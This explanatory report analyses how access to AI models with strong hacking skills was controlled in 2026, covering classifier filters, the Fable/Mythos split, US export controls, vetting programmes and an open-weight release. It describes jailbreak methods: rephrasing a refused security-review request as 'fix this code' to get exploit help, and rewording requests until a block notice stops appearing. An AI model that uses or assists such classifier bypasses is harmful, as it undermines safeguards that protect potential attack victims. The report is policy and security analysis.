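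Small teams can join Blue more easily than they could have joined Glasswing, but many others will get the best models before they do. An organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber even if it already has Red access. OpenAI's main response is a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. It is also using its own computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free. That may help a small water company more than a subscription would, because the company benefits without hiring anyone who can run the model.

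### Misuse by verified users

There appears to be no public report of a verified Daybreak user attacking somebody with the models. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts at misuse by criminals and by groups that want to copy its models by training on their answers. It hasn't said whether any of these people had passed its checks.

OpenAI's posts from April, May and August give no count of suspended members or of attacks traced to approved accounts, so the lack of reported misuse is only mildly encouraging. Few people have had access to the most permissive models, and they have also had it only for a short time. A competent intruder with a verified account would try to make the work look like an authorised test, and OpenAI might learn otherwise only when a victim complained.

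## Claude Fable 5: a public model with its hacking skills blocked

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block most hacking work. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went to vetted members of Project Glasswing. Glasswing and Daybreak limit hacking capability by restricting who may use it. With Fable, Anthropic tried to give everyone the model and withhold only its dangerous capabilities.

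### One model, two products

In the month before the June launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, named separately only because their safeguards differ. Both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a customer couldn't get the unblocked version by paying more.

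Most of what the public gained had little to do with security. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* reports that Fable converted an entire codebase in a day at the payments company Stripe. Anthropic said the job would have taken a team more than two months. Withholding such a model because it can also hack denies people large benefits, and most of those people would never have used it for hacking.

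Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks thought competition was part of the reason for the release, but he also saw a benefit for defenders. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), he argued that a capability "barely moves the needle" when only 200 organisations have it, and that defenders can work as fast as attackers once everyone can use the model on their own code. This is a good argument for wide release, but it applies poorly to Fable, whose filters block tasks such as searching code for vulnerabilities.

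### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose the small company with the file-sharing server asks Fable, through the Claude app, to check its upload code for security flaws. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes what happens next:

1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory. A file that contains attack code could therefore trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless.
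2. If a classifier flags the request, it stops Fable from answering. It can also cut off an answer that has already begun.
3. The app tells the user that the model has switched.
4. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the same request, and the app labels the answer with that model's name.
5. Opus 4.8 handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable. Switching back may lead to another block, because the classifiers will read the original request again.

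Users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Fable receive a refusal code that names the classifier. They have to opt in to have Opus 4.8 answer instead, according to Anthropic's developer guide.

The fallback to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, is meant to give users an answer even when Fable's own is blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk tasks. That is probably too broad, since even the older Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws in Firefox. But Opus 4.8 was public before Fable came out, so the fallback gives attackers nothing new.

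Opus 4.8 also has safeguards. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, it refused most requests for proofs of concept, so a user who asks for one may well get no help from either model. Anthropic tells people doing legitimate defensive work to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

Notices help honest users understand why an answer has changed, but they also show attackers where the classifier intervenes (WinBuzzer, 2026). An attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic makes this more expensive in biology, AI development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) by charging for requests that it blocks before any answer. These areas had the fewest false positives as of September. Anthropic doesn't charge for blocked security requests, which suggests that too many of them still came from honest users.

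### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin.

Requests range from the safest, such as ordinary coding, to the most dangerous, such as building a chain of exploits. In between are ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants to block both the ambiguous and the dangerous requests, and it adds a margin by placing the cut-off among the safe ones, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than for any previous model, and said it knew that this would frustrate users.

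In the earlier invented example, the filter screened 100,000 requests, caught 95 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 4,995 harmless ones. Suppose the developer makes it more cautious, so that it catches 99 malicious requests but flags 15% of the harmless ones, or 14,985. It now blocks 9,990 more harmless requests to stop four more malicious ones, or about 2,500 for each. That would be hard to justify if blocked users got no answer, but it is easier to accept if most of them get a decent answer from Opus 4.8.

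The margin also makes jailbreaks less harmful. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and a user who gets just past the cut-off gets answers to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which let people use the model more or less as if it had no safeguards.

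Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner sent Fable single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none.

An attacker can work gradually through a long conversation, which is harder for a filter to catch than a single request. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested Fable on multi-step exploitation work and told Information Age that it handed every turn to Opus 4.8. Fable also made no progress on Anthropic's own hacking benchmarks. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs, so the result shows how many tasks the classifiers cover but not how hard they are to evade.

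A large margin makes reports of jailbreaks harder to interpret. Someone who gets a blocked task past the classifier has bypassed a safeguard, even if the task was harmless and Anthropic had blocked it only as a precaution. Anthropic and the US government soon argued about a case like this.

### The "fix this code" dispute

Within days of the launch, the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable's safeguards. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Fable returned on 1 July.

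Anthropic had shown the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable refused. Fable did help when they then asked the models to "fix this code". The researchers manually turned the output, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches.

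Anthropic says the researchers got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. This is compatible with the milder account of a patch test, because a script that tests a patch by triggering the old flaw is also a proof of concept.

The two requests similarly needed much the same skill, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But Fable's safeguards blocked only the request that mentioned security.

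Anthropic checked whether the researchers had obtained anything that people couldn't get elsewhere. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

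Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the outside support for it is weaker than it appears. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter saying that other models could reproduce the results. But Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The other signers knew the models well, but if she was right, they hadn't seen the evidence.

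Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need to ask a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests that confirm that it works. She argued that removing this behaviour would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches, and that the same was true of every capable model, including foreign ones beyond US export controls.

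Anthropic's next step partly tested her argument. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, so the behaviour can be blocked. But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is roughly the harm to defence that Moussouris had predicted. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other requests that need the same skill.

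### What worried the government

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak Fable within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. Besides the Amazon report, officials had heard a similar claim from another security researcher.

It is reasonable to worry that attackers could get past the filters on any public model with a blocked skill. Only vetted users could send requests to Mythos Preview, but anyone, including a foreign intelligence agency, could open a Fable account and start testing the filters. Fable has all of Mythos 5's skill behind those filters. At launch, Andrew Rubin, head of the security firm Illumio, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* that limits at the interface don't change the underlying capability, and that attackers would go straight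 for it.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is also incomplete. The Amazon researchers used known and planted flaws that weaker models could find too. This shows that their results added little to what attackers could already do, but not what the technique would have produced on code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. If Fable had repaired such a flaw on request, the repair would have revealed where it was. No one appears to have tested this publicly.

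The later evidence is more reassuring. By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The worry about determined attackers was reasonable, but the Amazon report was weak evidence that one had bypassed the safeguards or was about to.

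The open letter made a riskier argument, that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If that were true, Anthropic would have had little reason to block the skill. Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so the letter was probably right about the flaws in the Amazon report but overstated its case about the models in general.

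### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a reported jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on capability gain and breadth, which describe what an attacker gets, and on ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. The last column of the table roughly estimates how the Amazon case would score, based on the public accounts.

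| Criterion | What raises the score | "Fix this code" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with other tools, including weaker AI models | Low, because weaker models matched the results |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low, because it unlocked one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | One prompt, or a couple of tries, is enough for an attack | Fairly low, because the wording was simple but the rest took manual work |
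| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and available online | Low at first, then high once the wording became public |

A score like this would have given officials a reason to treat the report as a minor problem. On the same criteria, a universal jailbreak would score high on breadth and, with a Mythos-class model, probably on capability gain too.

Capability gain matters most in the Amazon dispute and is the hardest to score. It depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a jailbreak that is serious in June might be trivial by December if rival models have caught up. It also depends on how hard the test cases are. A researcher who tries a new technique only on easy flaws will tend to score it too low.

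The June proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores, or who decides when a developer and a government disagree. Anthropic said the framework would change as partners commented. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also invited researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

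### How often Fable blocks people

At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and all blocked subjects, so it is weak evidence of how often Fable interrupts security work. If 3% of sessions involved security and the classifiers interrupted 90% of those, only 2.7% of all sessions would be affected. Anthropic tells people who use Fable for routine security tasks to expect high fallback rates. The open letter's signatories called the guardrails "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

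The safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to learn how capable the public model is. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and that some testers withheld their own prompts because Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days. Anthropic wants that data to detect attacks that spread across many requests and to reduce false positives.

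Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks twice. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, it had about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Across all subjects, blocks fell by about 55%.

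So for every 100 security requests that Fable 5.1 blocked, Fable 5.2 would block about 40. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but as with Gemini 4 Neon, a low number of blocks could come from a precise filter or a lax one. We also can't use the launch figure to work out what share of sessions Fable 5.2 interrupts, because Anthropic changed the classifiers in July and September as well.

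Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and by October Anthropic had put conservative security filters on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 too.

Customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, can now get a security review from Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme. They use a product called Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anybody has fixed them. Claude Security does some of the work that Fable refuses, though it presumably gives customers less freedom than prompting Mythos directly. A dishonest customer might still scan somebody else's open-source program, but only from a company account. The small company with the file-sharing server is less likely to have an Enterprise plan.

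### The pause on new general releases

Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of someone misusing a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

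In the same essay as the pause, Anthropic announced a separate six-week delay in training its next model. News reports differ on how much the pause covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says it applies to new advanced models in general, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says Anthropic has postponed some launches. Fable 5.2 was already public.

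Anthropic can sell a model like Fable only if its filters are strong enough to block the model's hacking skills, and each new model requires stronger filters. In June, the company judged the filters good enough. By November, it was holding back new models until the filters improved, even though this meant what Amodei called "costly delays" for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Its willingness to hold models back makes its claims about its safeguards somewhat more believable.

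A pause at one company can't stop an attacker from using another company's model. In outside tests, safeguards vary widely between companies, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers whom one model turns away could look for another that will help.

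## Governments deciding who may use a model

Governments tried to control hacking tools by law well before AI models could write them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In December 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its lists. Members write the lists into their own laws, so a badly worded entry can cause trouble in dozens of countries.

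### A rule that caught defenders

The members mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software by what it does. It must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protective countermeasures, and it must also either extract or alter data or redirect a program to run outside instructions.

A working exploit for the file-sharing server described earlier would fit this definition whether an attacker or a penetration tester uses it, because it defeats the machine's protections and makes the program run that person's instructions.

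The rule required a licence for systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and for the "technology", meaning technical information, for developing it, but not for the intrusion software itself. The control on technology caused problems for vulnerability disclosure, because a researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company often has to explain how to exploit it, and the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Incident responders had a similar problem, because they need to tell colleagues abroad how an attacker's tool gets past defences, and they can't wait weeks for a licence while the attack continues.

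In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed applying the rule to exports to every country except Canada. Security companies and researchers objected strongly, and the US went back to the other members to renegotiate the text. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon report on Fable, joined the US delegation as a technical expert.

In December 2017 the members agreed that the control on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. They defined disclosure as sharing a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". The US version, which took effect in March 2022, lets companies export many of the controlled tools without a licence unless they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use them on a system without its owner's permission.

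So a rule about a technology became workable only once it took account of purpose. Purpose is easier to judge under an export law than in a filter on an AI model. Exporters know their own purpose and usually know their customer, and if they lie, the authorities can spend months investigating and then prosecute. A model's developer has to judge a stranger within seconds. The members also took four years to agree on the exemptions, whereas Anthropic went from restricting Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5 in two months.

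### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A week before Fable came out, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). The order requires several agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for testing the hacking skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can't opt out of this part (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the government might not tell them the results.

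The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get early access, and work with officials to choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

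By the order's own terms, this part does not authorise mandatory licences, preclearance or permits. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with the "covered" label can't sue under it, and neither can a hospital that officials leave off the list of trusted partners.

Other parts of the order address problems that Project Glasswing ran into. Agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

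### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Ten days later, the government used a different law to take two models off the market. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that its researchers had found. This method was the subject of the "fix this code" dispute. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

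Accounts of the Friday differ, though they could both be true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

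Lutnick's letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the US. It didn't bar Americans in the US from using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

Suppose a software firm in Boston has 40 engineers, three of them foreign nationals, who all use Fable through a coding tool with one API key. Anthropic sees a single American customer and can't tell who typed which request. Some requests may come from an automated agent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the controls could also cover these indirect uses. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the three engineers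 are in Boston. Checking ordinary photo ID might not have helped either, since most US driving licences don't show citizenship.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the order could also keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model whose safeguards the government wanted them to repair.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can impose the requirement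 through a private "is informed" letter to one company, without public consultation.

The second provision fits the order poorly, because the listed countries are a small part of the world and the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence getting the models had some factual basis, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Handing over a model's weights would fairly clearly count, but a Fable user receives only answers, while the weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not treat remote access to software as an export.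 In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

The government has two possible answers. One is that a foreign laboratory could gradually extract the technology from a model's responses, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

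Rozenshtein discusses the other answer, that a model's output may be controlled technology if it contains information needed for something already on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, unlike a translated email. The letter named whole models instead of particular outputs, so the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution against filters that didn't work. This theory also makes the Wassenaar rule relevant, and that rule's exemptions would presumably protect an answer that helped somebody report a software flaw to the software's maker.

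No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access was restored, according to its law firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### From nationality to a list of names

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

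Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, therefore came back before Fable. This makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than they trusted Fable's filters. Within two weeks, the government had largely switched from restricting access by nationality to using a list of approved organisations. Because Anthropic restored access only for those organisations, a German engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted one couldn't.

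Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for testing.

S&P Global (2026) describes the change as a partial reversal, while Anthropic says the government lifted the controls. The accounts may differ partly because the government kept some influence over who could use the model after the formal rule had ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials on which other Glasswing members could have Mythos 5.

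### GPT-5.6 Sol: a request or an order?

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. "At their request", it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

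The government describes its role more narrowly. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied giving OpenAI permission for the later public release: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", and pointed to the executive order's ban on mandatory licensing. The framework that the order called for was not yet finished.

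These statements support the view that OpenAI agreed to the limit at the government's request. They don't show that the government ordered it, so *Fable’s Return and Fallout* goes too far in calling the preview "government-mandated".

It is less clear who chose the partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 companies and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI says only that it had given the government their names. Officials who see a list in advance can object to a company, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they could veto one.

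Companies also have more reason to comply with a government request when the government has just forced a competitor's models offline. After the Fable order, one person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies wouldn't risk defying the White House. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's voluntary path.

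Some evidence suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply giving in to a threat. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable went offline (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for releasing in phases. In its tests, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but hadn't produced a complete working exploit without help. OpenAI wasn't sure what people might achieve by combining the model with other tools.

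After more government testing, OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

### Nationality, approval and vetting compared

| Criterion | What it shows about intent | Who is accountable | What an excluded user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, as in the 12 June order | Very little about a person, but something about which state could put pressure on them | The Commerce Secretary, to Congress and the courts | Sue, or hope that the developer gets a licence |
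| Government approval, as in the 26 June list | Unknown, because the government hasn't published its criteria | The Commerce Secretary, who controls the list | Ask Anthropic or the department, with no published procedure |
| Company vetting, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes | Some evidence from the user's work and later conduct | The company | Usually reapply to the same company |

In the earlier invented example, 100 of a developer's 100,000 accounts are malicious. Suppose foreigners hold 80,000 of the accounts, including 95 of the malicious ones. Excluding foreigners would remove nearly all the attackers, but also 79,905 honest users, or about 840 for each attacker. A foreign account has a 0.12% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.10% for accounts in general, so nationality is very weak evidence of malice. In practice, the exclusion would stop fewer attackers, because they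 could steal an American customer's API key.

Nationality makes more sense as a guide to who might take the capability from an honest user, because a government can order its citizens or companies to hand over what they have. That risk, which Anthropic's own vetting also considers, is a reason to restrict particular countries. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries off its models, so extending the restriction worldwide mainly shut out allies and foreigners living in the US.

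Government approval could be better evidence than company vetting, because officials can use intelligence that no company has. We can't tell whether they used any for the June list.

A government should be more accountable than a company, since voters can remove it and courts can overrule it, but the June events only partly support this. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later told the House committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

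The problem with the GPT-5.6 preview was instead that neither OpenAI nor the White House accepted full responsibility for limiting access. OpenAI would have told a hospital that wanted Sol in late June that the government had requested the limit, and the White House would have said the decision was OpenAI's. The hospital would have had nobody to appeal to, whereas an order would have identified who issued it.

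### The national-security case

The government's case depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the Amazon technique as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. If the danger was as great as Sacks believed, avoiding an attack on a power grid or a bank was worth losing one model for a few weeks. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick expressed a similar fear in his letter, that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.

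A developer is also a poor judge of its own safeguards because it earns money by releasing the model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Shortly before the order, Amodei called for a power to block models if outside assessment found that they posed unacceptable risks. He wanted that power to come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

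An administration official told Axios that models at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government, so that it could first strengthen the national-security system's defences. The same argument supports Glasswing, except that here the government gets access first. Even the classified threshold has some justification, because foreign agencies could learn from a published test what worries the NSA, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold.

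The case for the June order is weaker than the general argument. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI later judged even Fable's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Unless officials had evidence they haven't published, it is hard to see why the danger called for a 90-minute deadline.

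### Governments as attackers

Governments also break into networks, which gives them a conflict of interest when they decide who gets a model. The NSA both spies on foreign communications and protects secret US systems. Under the executive order, its director decides which models are covered, and the government could have a covered model for 30 days before any outside defender. The order mentions conditions on how the government uses the model during that time, but doesn't state them or rule out offensive use.

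An agency that finds a flaw during those 30 days could send it to the new clearinghouse for repair or keep it for its own operations. The US already has a procedure for making that choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but the order doesn't mention it.

Little is publicly known about whether governments have used frontier models for hacking. GTG-1002 is the best-documented case, but its link to the Chinese state rests mainly on Anthropic's attribution. On the US side, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions claims that AI models supported the operation to extract Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela. It doesn't describe what the models did, so the support could have been sorting documents rather than hacking.

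Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which ended with the company on a national-security blacklist, was about domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so we can't infer anything from it about cyberattacks. There appears to be no public confirmation that US agencies have used Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to break into foreign systems, but agencies would normally keep such operations secret.

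### The critics' case

Few of the critics oppose all government involvement. RUSI contrasts the order's classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that also lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the June directive was plausible, but objected mainly to a "standardless" letter based on disputed facts.

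Without a standard, it is hard to rule out retaliation. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the directive. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) notes that OpenAI met far less political pushback when it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos, on 22 June. But the OpenAI model went only to selected partners, while anyone could open a Fable account, which weakens the comparison as evidence of retaliation. The request over GPT-5.6 also suggests that officials cared about capability and not only about Anthropic, though the order to Anthropic, unlike that request, threatened criminal penalties.

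Another complaint is that the response was disproportionate. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the US lacks a standard process for evaluating these risks and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Anthropic eventually dealt with the Amazon technique by training a new classifier. An order could have required that classifier by a fixed date and left Fable online for work unrelated to security. Officials reply that they first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pause access. Clearer rules might have prevented the argument, and some researchers have since proposed a federal access programme.

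Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift in which governments move from deciding whether a model should exist to deciding who may use it and for what purpose. Companies then have to monitor their users and judge intent on the government's behalf. They already do this badly, and they would also face the risk that officials treat any jailbreak as a failure.

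The order also took a security tool away from defenders. Most defenders lost only Fable, which already blocked much of their work, but Glasswing's members lost Mythos 5. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. RUSI expects countries that can lose a US model overnight to build their own or rely more on open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models that the Commerce Department can't switch off.

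## GLM-5.3: when anyone can download the capability

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It published the weights in late August. Anyone with enough computing power can now run GLM-5.3 without an account or an identity check.

Project Glasswing, Daybreak and Fable's filters all depend on people reaching a model through its developer's servers, so they are less useful if an attacker can download a model that does the same work. How much less useful depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up and on what defenders do in the meantime.

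### Two weeks of preparation

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June. All the improvement came from further training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking skill "developed faster than we expected".

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. But Z.ai hadn't intended the model to get so much better at writing exploits, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training a model to find flaws for defenders may therefore also make it better at attacking.

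During the delay, selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered free scans to maintainers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

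Z.ai held back only the weights and the most sensitive exploit features. Subscribers could already use GLM-5.3 through the company's servers, so Z.ai could monitor how people used the model while it still controlled it. Two weeks is very little time to repair software. It may be enough to install existing patches, but most of the flaws in a new ledger won't have one.

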